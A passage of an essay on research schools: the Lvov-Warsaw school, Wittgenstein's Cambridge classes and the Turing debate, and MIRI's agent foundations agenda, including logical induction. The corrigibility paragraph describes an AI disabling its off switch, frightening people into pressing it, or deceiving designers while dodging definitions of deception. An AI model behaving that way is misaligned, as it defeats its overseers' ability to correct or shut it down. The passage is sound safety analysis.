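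Ajdukiewicz argued in the early 1930s that the meanings of words in a language determine which sentences its speakers must accept. In his idealised languages, nobody can add a word without changing the meanings of the others, so two different languages of this kind cannot be translated into each other. Experience then never forces us to accept a sentence, because we can always change languages. He soon gave up this view because he had decided that such languages are fictions and Tarski had found a fault in his account of meaning.

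Several things allowed the pupils to differ this much. Twardowski's rules applied to how a view was stated and supported, so materialists and priests could follow them equally well. He kept philosophy apart from world-views, meaning the religious and political convictions that people cannot fully justify, so Catholics such as Jan Salamucha could later join the school. He also published so little that his pupils had no system to defend. In an article on the school, Grądzka reports the common view that he preferred to share ideas and was pleased to see students improve them. Brentano also shared his ideas in conversation, but he expected pupils to accept them. Pupils with chairs in other cities also did not need Twardowski's approval.

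According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lvov-Warsaw School*, most members of the school rejected scepticism, believed that truth is absolute and, like Brentano, were realists about knowledge. Twardowski's pupil Izydora Dąmbska therefore went slightly too far when she wrote, in a passage reproduced in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Kazimierz Twardowski*, that the group was not united by "any common doctrine". A relativist would probably have had a harder time in the seminar than a materialist did.

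### Philosophers or mathematicians?

Twardowski was not a logician and did not claim to be one, so one can argue that the school's best results owe little to him. In newly independent Poland, the mathematician Zygmunt Janiszewski had proposed that his colleagues concentrate on set theory, topology and their applications, and his programme gave logic and the foundations of mathematics an important place. Wacław Sierpiński, back from Moscow, helped carry it out. Polish logicians freely used set-theoretic methods, and Tarski's work depends on them.

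A comparison of Lwów and Warsaw supports this view. Twardowski and Ajdukiewicz's students in Lwów, such as Dąmbska, Maria Kokoszyńska and Henryk Mehlberg, were mostly philosophers. The large group of logicians came from Warsaw, where Łukasiewicz and Leśniewski taught mathematics students.

Jan Łukasiewicz and Stanisław Leśniewski, who taught logic in Warsaw, both came from Twardowski's circle. The Warsaw mathematicians gave these two philosophers, who had modest mathematical training, chairs in their own faculty, an experiment no other country tried. Łukasiewicz was already lecturing on logic in Lwów in 1906. Jadacki points out that Twardowski's unpublished lectures covered George Boole and other nineteenth-century reformers of logic, and that he gave a course in 1899 on attempts to reform the subject. Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic grew from a philosophical question and needs only the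 arithmetic of 0, ½ and 1. Twardowski deserves credit for the teachers and some of their questions, and the mathematicians for most of the technique and many of the students.

Twardowski's circle did not control appointments even in Lwów. In 1930 the science faculty there filled a new chair of logic. Twardowski, Kotarbiński, Leśniewski and Łukasiewicz all supported Tarski, but the faculty chose Leon Chwistek, a painter and logician. In *Two Poles Worlds Apart*, Trybus and Linsky attribute Chwistek's success to his connections.

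### War and after

Twardowski retired in 1930 and died in February 1938. A year later his former students held their first reunion in Lwów, voted to publish his manuscripts and agreed to meet again in 1940. The school then had about 80 active scholars.

The Germans murdered many of the school's Jewish members. Adolf Lindenbaum, his wife Janina Hosiasson (who had worked out axioms for inductive logic), Wajsberg, Moses Presburger and Zygmunt Schmierer all died during the war, as did the priest Salamucha. Leśniewski had died in 1939, a few months before the invasion of Poland. Tarski was in America when the invasion began and settled at Berkeley. Łukasiewicz ended up in Dublin, Mehlberg in Toronto and then Chicago, and Bolesław Sobociński at Notre Dame. Lwów became a Soviet city, and most of its Poles had to leave.

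For about three years after the war, philosophers in Poland worked much as before. In 1949 the communist authorities began a campaign against "bourgeois" philosophy, which eased after 1956. Kotarbiński, Ajdukiewicz and Czeżowski stayed in Poland and kept working, and in 1957 Kotarbiński became president of the Polish Academy of Sciences. Andrzej Mostowski, who had studied logic in Warsaw before the war, continued to work on it there. The school no longer existed as an organised group, but its standards of argument helped Polish philosophy keep its academic quality under communism.

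Outside Poland, philosophers paid much less attention to Kotarbiński and Ajdukiewicz than to the logicians. Language does not fully explain this, because many of the philosophical works appeared in German, French or English. A logician in Berkeley could use Tarski's theorems without caring where they came from, but a reader had to take an interest in a whole way of doing philosophy before Ajdukiewicz's conventionalism seemed worth studying.

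## Wittgenstein's classes at Cambridge

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) taught philosophy at Cambridge between January 1930 and the summer of 1947, with breaks for stays in Norway and for war work. Unlike Twardowski, who had founded a society, a laboratory and a journal in Lwów, he founded no such institutions and usually taught fewer than twenty people in a college room. The *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), an early work on how sentences picture facts, was the only philosophical book he published in his lifetime. Yet in the 1950s most philosophers at Oxford and Cambridge used methods that came from his later teaching.

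### Thinking aloud

*The Wittgenstein Lectures, Revisited* (Klagge 2019) reconstructs the classes from letters, diaries and pupils' notes. When a colleague asked what title to announce for the first course, Wittgenstein was silent for a long time and then chose "Philosophy". In 1930 he gave a lecture of about an hour each week and held a discussion of at least two hours. About fifteen people came, among them G. E. Moore, the professor of philosophy, who took notes. Later Wittgenstein usually held two sessions a week of about two hours each, often in his own sparsely furnished rooms in Trinity College.

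Wittgenstein prepared by writing and thinking about a problem for days, then came to class almost without notes and tried to think it through again. He often got stuck and walked about muttering that he was a fool. One pupil, Wasfi Hijab, estimated that a two-hour class might contain fifteen or twenty minutes of silence. In a 1936 diary entry, Wittgenstein admitted that he had often cheated by pretending to understand something he only hoped would become clear to him.

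Wittgenstein used his classes to work on his own unfinished thoughts, and he wanted the class to keep him going with questions and objections. Pupils disagreed about how much the class contributed. Desmond Lee remembered the discussions as largely a monologue, while Maurice Cornforth, from the same year, remembered arguing furiously with Wittgenstein and the other students.

Wittgenstein did not want casual visitors. He told Hijab that he was like a piano teacher, passing on a technique, and that anyone who heard only a few minutes would take it for noise. According to Big Think's *Turing and Wittgenstein*, he interviewed applicants and turned away the American philosopher Ernest Nagel because he wanted no tourists. Even so, 31 people came to the first class in 1947, in a room that comfortably held twelve, and ten remained by the last.

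Rush Rhees, later one of Wittgenstein's closest pupils, tried a few classes in the autumn of 1933 and decided not to go back. He wrote to a former teacher that Wittgenstein explained one simile with another, that listeners learned only that everything was "tremendously difficult", and that this was bad teaching. He had heard that students had to attend for a long time to get anything out of the classes, and he was willing to believe it, "but life is short". Within two years he was attending regularly. Moore, who attended for years, wrote in his 1942 autobiography that Wittgenstein had a successful method that Moore himself had "never been able to understand clearly enough to use" (quoted in *Wittgenstein*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

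Wittgenstein knew that he was teaching taste, and noted in 1931 that a philosophy teacher gives pupils food to change their taste, not because they already like it. In notes for a class he wrote that he did not want pupils to agree with his opinions but to investigate "in the right way". Pupils of such a teacher may be free to hold any opinion, but only he can tell them whether they have investigated properly.

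### The Blue and Brown Books

In the autumn of 1933, between 30 and 40 people turned up for a course Wittgenstein had announced for mathematicians. After three or four weeks he told them he could not go on. He offered instead to dictate to a small group, which included the geometer H. S. M. Coxeter, the logician R. L. Goodstein and Alice Ambrose, an American philosopher. He had the text copied and bound in blue paper, and people called it the Blue Book. The next year he dictated the Brown Book to Ambrose and Francis Skinner, a young mathematician.

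The copies spread further than Wittgenstein intended. He sent one to Russell, warning that it was hard to follow because it was meant only for people who had heard the lectures. A. J. Ayer, an Oxford philosopher, read them at Oxford years later. He recalled in *Wittgenstein* (1958) that people treated them as "esoteric documents" and that Oxford readers had to promise not to copy them. Stumpf had complained that Brentano's pupils could cite only lectures and conversations. Wittgenstein's pupils had a text, but they could not publish it or show it freely to a critic.

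Wittgenstein also controlled what his students wrote down. He told one student in a class on aesthetics to stop taking notes, because somebody might one day publish passing remarks as his considered opinions. Another student, with permission, took down a few classes in shorthand and typed them up, including Wittgenstein's curses. Wittgenstein was furious, and the student did not come back.

### The words pupils took away

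The Blue Book contains an early version of the term *language game*, which pupils soon used widely. A language game is a use of words together with the activity it belongs to. In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. The assistant has to know what to do when he hears the word, as well as which kind of stone it names. Wittgenstein wanted philosophers who were puzzled by a word such as "know" or "time" to look for the activities in which people use it.

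*Family resemblance* is Wittgenstein's alternative to the idea that everything a word applies to must have some feature in common. Among games, chess and football have winners and losers, but patience is played alone. Chess and patience need no physical skill, but football does. Games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family may share a nose or a way of walking without all of them having any one trait. If the word "game" works without a common feature, a philosopher who demands a single definition of "knowledge" or "art" may be asking for one that doesn't exist.

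A *form of life* is the whole pattern of activity that a way of speaking depends on. Wittgenstein observed that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but it makes no sense to say the dog believes he will come the day after tomorrow. However clever it is, a dog does not count days, make appointments or do any of the other things that give such a belief its content.

Each term marks a real point, but people can also use it to end an argument too early. From the 1960s D. Z. Phillips, a pupil of Rhees, described religious belief as having its own standards, which scientific criticism fails to address. Kai Nielsen replied in 1967 that this use of Wittgenstein protected religion from any criticism. Similarly, Wittgenstein once suggested asking how one would verify a statement, as one way among others of clarifying its use, and later complained that people had turned the suggestion into a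 dogma.

At the end of his 1939 lectures he told the class: "The seed I'm most likely to sow is a certain jargon."

### Turing and the bridge

Alan Turing, then 26, attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics. He had already published the paper that defined computation using an idealised machine. According to Coeur et esprit's *La discussion sur la contradiction et le paradoxe entre Turing et Wittgenstein* (2020), he was teaching his own course on the same subject. He did not need Wittgenstein's approval and voiced his disagreements.

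Wittgenstein held that mathematical statements work more like rules than like descriptions. If someone counts 624 apples in 25 boxes of 25, we conclude that an apple is missing or that the count was wrong, rather than that $25 \times 25$ is not 625. On this view, a contradiction in mathematics is more like an order to go and not to go than like a false description, because it leaves people not knowing what to do.

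Wittgenstein discussed the liar paradox with Turing in class. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he is not lying, from which it follows that he is, and so on. "Well, so what?" Wittgenstein asked. Turing answered that people normally take a contradiction as a sign that something has gone wrong, and that here they could not find the mistake. Wittgenstein replied that there was no mistake. He said logicians feared contradictions because in ordinary logic anything follows from one, so they could make it a rule to draw no conclusions from a contradiction.

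Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, distinguishes two objections that Turing made to Wittgenstein's rule against drawing conclusions from a contradiction. One is that the rule would not be enough. Suppose a calculus yields both $12 \times 12 = 144$ and, many pages later, $12 \times 12 \neq 144$. From the first line an engineer may infer "either $12 \times 12 = 144$ or this cable will hold fifty tonnes", since an "either … or" statement is true if one half is true. The later line rules out the first half, so the engineer concludes that the cable will hold fifty tonnes. The engineer has followed the rule, because neither step draws a conclusion from a written contradiction.

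Preventing this requires forbidding one of the ordinary steps, usually the second. Logics that do so are called paraconsistent, and Stanisław Jaśkowski, a pupil of Łukasiewicz, published an early one in 1948. So Wittgenstein's proposal can work, but it requires a different logic, not just a decision to leave contradictions alone.

Turing's other objection was that a contradiction would do harm when people applied the calculus, "in which case a bridge may fall down". Wittgenstein answered that bridges fall either because the engineers had a wrong natural law, such as a wrong coefficient, or because somebody multiplied wrongly. Turing described clerks who use a system of calculation to build a bridge. The bridge falls, and someone then finds a contradiction in the system. Turing said nobody could be confident in a calculus without knowing that it had no hidden contradiction. Wittgenstein called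 this "an enormous mistake". Turing then argued that someone who learned to multiply in Gottlob Frege's logical system, which contains Russell's paradox, could use the paradox to get a wrong product. Wittgenstein replied that nobody would call that multiplying, and that arithmetic does not rest on Frege's logic.

The philosopher Charles Chihara later sided with Turing. In his version, the engineers follow every rule correctly and their physics is right, but the rules themselves are faulty, so rechecking their work would reveal no mistake. Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein. He argues that if the engineers have adopted a logic that forbids drawing conclusions from contradictions, anyone who drew such a conclusion broke a rule, and a careful check would find that mistake like any other.

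This defence covers only engineers who have already changed their logic. Turing's clerks have not, because they do not know there is a contradiction to guard against, so I think Turing was right about them. But Wittgenstein was right about ordinary arithmetic. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system in 1901, and no engineer had to recalculate a bridge, because the way people multiply is older and better tested than any logical system meant to underlie it. Turing's demand for certainty was also too strong. Gödel had proved in 1931 that a consistent system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any guarantee relies on further assumptions, which people may also doubt.

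The exchange was a good outside check while it lasted, but only the people in the room heard it. Cora Diamond published the lectures in 1976 from the notes of four pupils, and Chihara's criticism came out the following year.

### Alice Ambrose's article

Ambrose had a harder time when she disagreed. In April 1935 the journal *Mind*, which Moore edited, printed the first part of her article "Finitism in Mathematics". Finitists doubt that statements about infinite collections make sense unless somebody has a method of settling them. Wittgenstein had discussed the idea in class with a rope that ran out of the window and across the court. Whether it makes sense to call the rope infinitely long depends on how people test its length. If they only measure it foot by foot, they may find it longer than any length they choose, but no result would count as finding it infinitely long. He then imagined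 a machine with a dial, on which the rope's length is proportional to the tangent of the pointer's angle. The tangent has no finite value at 90 degrees, so if the pointer reached 90, people might well say that the rope was infinite.

Loner calls the article the first published exposition of Wittgenstein's thinking after the *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein thought it misrepresented him and was not ready, and advised her to withdraw the second part. She accepted that he was the best judge of his own views but thought the article publishable. Moore agreed and told her to go ahead.

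According to Ray Monk's biography, Wittgenstein broke with Ambrose at once. Cambridge University Library's *‘It is a person’s privilege to go to hell’*, which draws on the letters, describes a slower break. Wittgenstein stopped dictating the Brown Book but went on supervising her doctorate. They then quarrelled about what he took to be her arrogance, she wrote him an angry letter, and he resigned as her adviser. The library places this after her return to America. However, a reader's comment on the same page quotes a letter from Ambrose to Wittgenstein dated 16 May 1935, a Thursday, and Wittgenstein told Moore that she had written after talking to Moore "on Thursday". The final quarrel may therefore have happened in Cambridge, within weeks of the article.

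In the May letter she wrote that further discussion would probably not satisfy Wittgenstein unless he dictated the article, and she refused to take part in that. In a 1936 letter she recalled telling him that he used his power over people "to extract worship". Skinner sided with Wittgenstein and stopped speaking to her.

Moore's position mattered a great deal here because he edited *Mind*, which Wittgenstein did not control, and Wittgenstein respected him and could not overrule him. A young Italian geometer who crossed Severi in the same year would have had nobody like Moore to turn to. Ambrose finished her doctorate, taught for decades in the United States and published her notes of Wittgenstein's lectures in 1979.

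### Leaving philosophy

Wittgenstein urged several of his best pupils not to become professional philosophers. Maurice Drury became a doctor with his encouragement, and Skinner gave up mathematics to work as a mechanic. He also tried to talk Norman Malcolm, an American who attended in 1939, out of an academic career, but Malcolm taught at Cornell for most of his life. Wittgenstein tried to leave philosophy himself. He visited the Soviet Union in 1935 to look for work as a labourer, but was offered only jobs in philosophy. When Cambridge elected him professor in 1939, he told a friend that a job opening and closing crossing gates might have been much better for him.

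Wittgenstein believed that academic life encouraged cleverness and pretence, and he may well have been right to advise some of his pupils to leave it. But the advice was bad for the school, because it led the able pupils who trusted him most to leave, and those who stayed had to ignore him on a matter he cared about.

### Imitation

Pupils picked up Wittgenstein's manner along with his questions. Malcolm wrote in his memoir that few of them could avoid copying Wittgenstein's gestures, intonation and exclamations, and that the imitations could look ridiculous beside the original. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a friend of Wittgenstein's, spoke several times at the Moral Sciences Club, the Cambridge philosophy society. He recalled in 1970 that its members revered Wittgenstein so much that they jeered when a speaker mentioned any other philosopher. Ryle thought this was disastrous for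 the students and unhealthy for Wittgenstein.

The most damaging testimony comes from Georg Kreisel, whom Wittgenstein thought the ablest philosopher he had met who was also a mathematician. Kreisel attended during the war and again in 1946–47. He found the classes tense and often incoherent, though on a Friday walk Wittgenstein could sketch the next day's two-hour class in a few minutes. In a 1958 review, Kreisel judged the posthumous *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* a surprisingly slight product of a brilliant mind. Two years later he wrote that early contact with Wittgenstein's outlook had hindered his understanding of philosophy more than it had helped. By then he was a leading proof theorist, so he was well placed to judge Wittgenstein's remarks on mathematics, but less so those on language and the mind.

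Malcolm defended Wittgenstein by saying that he frightened people because he was ruthlessly honest, most of all with himself. This explains the fear but does not answer Ryle, whose complaint was about the audience. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish logician who first attended in 1939, conceded more. In a 1955 biographical sketch, he reported that Wittgenstein thought his own teaching harmed independent minds, and said he feared Wittgenstein was right. Von Wright thought pupils learned Wittgenstein's expressions before his ideas because the style was so attractive and the ideas were so hard to absorb. In Wittgenstein's defence, he argued that great thinkers have their real effect indirectly, often on people who were never their disciples.

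In 1940 Wittgenstein wrote that a teacher may raise pupils to a height that is not natural to them, so that they sink back when he leaves the room. He added that this was perhaps true of himself.

### Elizabeth Anscombe

The best evidence against the charge of imitation is the work of Elizabeth Anscombe, who came to the classes in 1942. She recalled being trapped for years by phenomenalism, the view that talk about physical objects is really talk about one's own sensations. She did not believe it but could not see what was wrong with it. The central thought was that she had *this* in her experience and defined "yellow" as *this*. In a class of 1944 she said that she still wanted to say "Blue is *there*". Some of the older pupils laughed, but Wittgenstein wondered aloud what medicine she needed. He asked her to suppose people had a word "painy" for a property of certain surfaces.

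Presumably a painy surface is one that hurts to touch. Children could learn to call surfaces painy much as they learn to call them blue, and nobody would be tempted to say that the pain itself was on the surface. Anscombe reported that the medicine worked. The story also shows how much the method depended on Wittgenstein, who had to find on the spot the right comparison for one person's difficulty.

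In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe applied what she had learned to a question of her own, what makes an action intentional. She begins, as Wittgenstein might have, with ordinary talk. An action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. She imagines a man pumping water that someone has poisoned into a house's cistern. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the people in the house. All four descriptions fit the one thing he is doing, and the answers to "Why?" put them in order. If the pump also clicks out a rhythm and he has not noticed, the question "Why are you clicking out that rhythm?" gets no answer of this kind, so he is not doing that intentionally.

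Anscombe also argued that philosophers go wrong when they treat people's knowledge of what they are doing as a kind of observation. In her example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical. But if the shopper's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective's does not, the mistake is in the list. She thought that a person's knowledge of his own action is like the shopper's list.

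Anscombe's short numbered sections and attention to usage come from Wittgenstein, but her use of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas does not. A student who heard him in 1929 wrote that Wittgenstein had "no interest in anything historical". Her moral purpose did not come from him either. In 1956 she had opposed Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan, and she objected to the excuse that he had only signed a piece of paper. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who did not belong to the Cambridge circle, adopted her idea that one action has many descriptions but rejected her view that reasons are not causes. He could do this only because she had stated her position in terms that outsiders could argue with.

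Other pupils also found their own subjects. Von Wright founded the modern logic of obligation in 1951, and Goodstein proved a theorem about sequences of whole numbers that logicians still teach. Neither result depends on Wittgenstein's idea of language games. Rhees, by contrast, spent much of his life on Wittgenstein's questions and papers. Yorick Smythies, who attended more of the classes than almost anyone, worked for years on an edition of his lecture notes but never completed it.

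### The papers

Wittgenstein resigned his chair at the end of 1947, mainly to finish his second book, and died in April 1951 without publishing it. No seminar continued his classes, but the next three holders of the chair, von Wright, John Wisdom and Anscombe, had all attended them.

In January 1951 Wittgenstein made Rhees, Anscombe and von Wright his heirs. In his will he gave them the copyright in all his unpublished writings, about 18,000 pages, and asked them to publish as many "as they think fit" (Kenny 2006). The *Philosophical Investigations*, with Anscombe's English translation, came out in 1953, and Kenny credits the three with promptly producing serviceable editions in the first decade.

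For nearly fifty years most readers knew the later Wittgenstein through what these three former pupils selected. *Editorial Approaches to Wittgenstein's Nachlass* (Erbacher 2015) uses their letters to show that their different ways of editing produced significantly different kinds of book. Rhees, for example, left whole chapters of a long typescript out of *Philosophical Grammar* (1969), including one on the nature of philosophy. Wittgenstein's heirs mostly printed his own sentences, unlike Brentano's editors in Prague, but readers still could not tell what the heirs had left out.

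Outsiders only gradually became able to compare Wittgenstein's published remarks with his manuscripts. Von Wright published a catalogue of the papers in 1969, and scholars could buy microfilms of most of them from about the same time. *A brief history of Wittgenstein editing*, by a trustee of the estate, describes the complicated copyright arrangements, a failed project at Tübingen and the electronic edition that Bergen and Oxford eventually completed. From around 2000, anyone with access to that edition could make the comparison.

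### The fall in standing

The anthropologist and philosopher Ernest Gellner attacked the whole movement in *Words and Things* (1959). One of his targets was an argument that some of Wittgenstein's admirers used against sceptics. Applied to free will, the argument was that people learn the phrase "of his own free will" from cases such as a bridegroom who marries without pressure, so free will must exist. Gellner objected that an established usage can rest on a false belief, as when a village agrees on whom to call a witch. He also thought that if philosophers had to accept forms of life as given, no custom could be criticised. Ryle, who by then edited *Mind*, refused to have the book reviewed, saying it was abusive. The refusal reflected badly on the movement, especially since Ryle had disliked the closed atmosphere at Cambridge.

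Gellner's book probably had little to do with the decline. Tripodi (2020), in *Analytic Philosophy and the Later Wittgensteinian Tradition*, finds that Wittgenstein's methods were still widely accepted in the 1950s, but that by the 1980s philosophers considered him somewhat marginal. Most analytic philosophers were hostile to Gellner, and the centre of the subject had in any case moved from Britain to the United States. W. V. Quine and others there treated philosophy as continuous with science, whereas Wittgenstein had insisted that it was a different kind of activity, with no theories of its own.

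Money also mattered, because from the mid-1970s American universities had far fewer posts to offer. In *Academic success in America*, Bonino and Tripodi (2020) compared the topics of American philosophy dissertations from 1981 to 2010 with the candidates' later careers. Candidates who wrote on Wittgenstein did badly, and Bonino and Tripodi attribute the decline largely to the people who controlled hiring. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the dissertations had been weaker or if the strongest students had already gone elsewhere. Wittgenstein's method also suited a competitive market poorly, because it offered little of the routine, finishable work that Morrell thought a school needs. A student who shows that a puzzle was never real has nothing to build on afterwards, and a hiring committee that did not feel the puzzle will see no result.

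Wittgenstein's books remained influential after his school declined. In 1982 Saul Kripke, an American logician who was ten when Wittgenstein died, published a short book on the *Investigations*. He asked what fact about a person's past makes it true that by "plus" they meant addition, and not another operation that gives the same answer for every sum they have done so far. Malcolm and other former pupils protested that this was not Wittgenstein's argument, but philosophers who had never cared about Wittgenstein took it up. In a poll Douglas Lackey conducted at the end of the 1990s, American philosophy teachers ranked the *Investigations* first among the books of the century.

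## Yudkowsky, MIRI and agent foundations

The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend, even when those systems reason better than their makers. Nobody knows how to state human goals exactly, and almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer without a university degree, was one of the first people to take this problem seriously, and much of the field's early vocabulary comes from him and MIRI, the institute he co-founded.

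Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to making such AI safe. For several years it mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning and AI, many of them for LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made mathematical research its main work.

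Unlike the books Wittgenstein dictated, Yudkowsky's essays were free to anyone, so thousands of people learned his terms without meeting him. The research school, in Geison's sense, was a small staff in Berkeley, California, but the lineage was far larger.

### The problems of 2014

Nate Soares, a former software engineer who soon became MIRI's director, and the mathematician Benya Fallenstein wrote the list of problems that the school worked on. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They wanted problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered more for alignment than for AI in general, and that would be unsafe to leave to a future AI. Choosing neglected problems was sensible for a small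 institute, but it meant that few outsiders could check the answers.

Soares and Fallenstein defended starting with theory by comparing AI with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches backwards from the end through a tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer could build the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar ideal solution for intelligence in general. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that application has often come before theory, but argued that this order was too dangerous for AI.

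**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. A person can know exactly how a machine is built and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis.

Decision theory is the study of which of an agent's available actions is best. Suppose a program plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent treats its copy's choice as fixed, defecting always scores more. But the copies must choose alike, so either both get 3 or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy, and what an agent should do if the other program matches it only 98 per cent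 of the time. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence of the other's then expects 2.94 points from cooperating and 1.08 from defecting. Nobody had a general rule for when to reason this way.

Trust in successors, which MIRI's researchers called Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that designs a smarter agent. The designer cannot check every move its successor will make, because if it could, it would be as smart as the successor. It would have to reason that the successor thinks as it does and that its own thinking is sound. Gödel's 1931 limit on consistency proofs blocks this for agents that rely on formal proof. An agent that insisted on proving its successor consistent could approve only successors with a weaker logic than its own.

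Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it. An agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If the designers reward it for being off, it has a reason to press the switch itself, or to frighten someone into pressing it. Penalties for deception do not help much, since the agent would look for behaviour that misleads people without meeting the designers' definition of deception.

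The agenda also covered how an agent should model a world that contains it, and how a machine could learn what people value. Yudkowsky had worked on several of these problems, but the agenda also drew on a decision theory by Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, and on Paul Christiano's work on probabilities for logical statements. It came from a small circle that met largely online.

### Workshops and taste

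MIRI spread the programme through research workshops, summer fellowships and a web forum for technical notes, which the Alignment Forum replaced in 2018. That year MIRI directed newcomers to a research guide and to exercises by its researcher Scott Garrabrant on fixed points, the values that a function leaves unchanged. Exercises like these are the school's closest equivalent to Morrell's simple, reliable technique, because a student can finish one in an afternoon and learn a tool that the research uses.

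The research problems were much harder to delegate. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that in its early years MIRI had known how to speed up its work only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, and had required new hires to match its research taste extremely closely. Hiring for shared taste saves a small group from arguing about what to work on, but it also screens out the recruits most likely to think the problems are the wrong ones.

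### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from the rule that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. But a mathematician who has not computed the digit should give a 7 a probability of about one in ten.

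Their reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. The aim is for the reasoner to give sentences high probabilities long before the prover proves them.

The criterion for doing this well comes from betting. On day $n$ the reasoner gives the sentence $\phi$ the probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, which is also the price of a share that pays one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy or sell at that price. A trader is a strategy that looks at each day's prices and places orders. On day $n$, a trader's holdings have one value for each way of assigning true and false to the sentences that does not contradict what the prover has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these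 values have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a fixed sum for unlimited gain. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the time the trader needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Without this limit, a trader could work out the digits of π in advance and buy only the winning shares.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, sketch how requiring that no trader can exploit the market produces good reasoning. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents for ever. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. Each round would earn at least 20 cents, and since the trader never held more than one share, it could never be more than 40 cents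 down. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price must settle.

A similar argument shows that the reasoner never becomes certain of a sentence the prover cannot decide. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share below 50 cents, one below 25 cents, one below 12.5 cents and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. The prover never refutes the sentence, so every share could still pay out, and the possible gain has no limit. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, a logical inductor reasoning from them would give the continuum hypothesis, which Luzin's pupils could not settle, a final probability strictly between 0 and 1.

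Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. In the simplest case, there is one trader and one sentence. The trader's order must change smoothly with the price, so either there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, or it buys at every price, or it sells at every price. The reasoner sets the price at the no-trade point in the first case, at one dollar in the second and at zero in the third, and the trader cannot profit in any of them. For many sentences at once, a fixed-point theorem supplies suitable prices. The construction then combines all efficient traders into a single firm, with budgets that cap what each can lose, and sets the prices against the firm.

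"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it is far too slow to use. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can give a useful estimate of how long that is. The algorithm does not decide what to think about or what to do. It is also unclear how it weighs one piece of mathematical evidence against another. For example, a logical inductor is guaranteed to reach sensible beliefs about the twin prime conjecture eventually, but the guarantee doesn't specify how much a new theorem about gaps between primes should raise confidence in the conjecture.

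### What outsiders made of it

Any logician with time to read well over a hundred pages can check the theorems in MIRI's "Logical Induction", and a 2017 version appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference. Judging whether such theorems help align an AI is much harder.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became MIRI's largest funder, asked outside academics and its own advisers to review several MIRI papers. It judged the work to be roughly what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and gave MIRI $500,000, with reservations. A year later it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably.

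Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, explained his doubts about the whole approach in 2017. He thought this kind of theory was unlikely to guide the design of the systems people would build, and he saw more promise in training systems to learn from people. In its fundraising the previous winter, MIRI had pointed donors to four favourable evaluations, including one by Dewey. Someone can doubt an institute's programme and still think the institute deserves money, particularly when hardly anyone else is working on the problem. But all four evaluators already took the danger from AI seriously, so their support is weak evidence of how other computer scientists viewed the work.

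MIRI's supporters have given several accounts of how the theory should help. It might yield principles for building a safe system, show engineers which designs will fail, or make researchers less confused about what they are trying to do. Soares preferred the last, which he called "deconfusion" and defined as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. Thanks to Georg Cantor, a student today can reason about it better than the best mathematicians of 1700 could. On this view, logical induction counts as progress, even though nobody should expect engineers to use it, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any sensible way to give probabilities to mathematical claims.

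Cantor is a fair example, but other mathematicians could test his ideas by using them. Soares admitted that for the moment people had to judge MIRI's work "mostly via abstract arguments", with little support from demonstrations. This left the judgement to people who shared MIRI's taste.

### Agents inside their world

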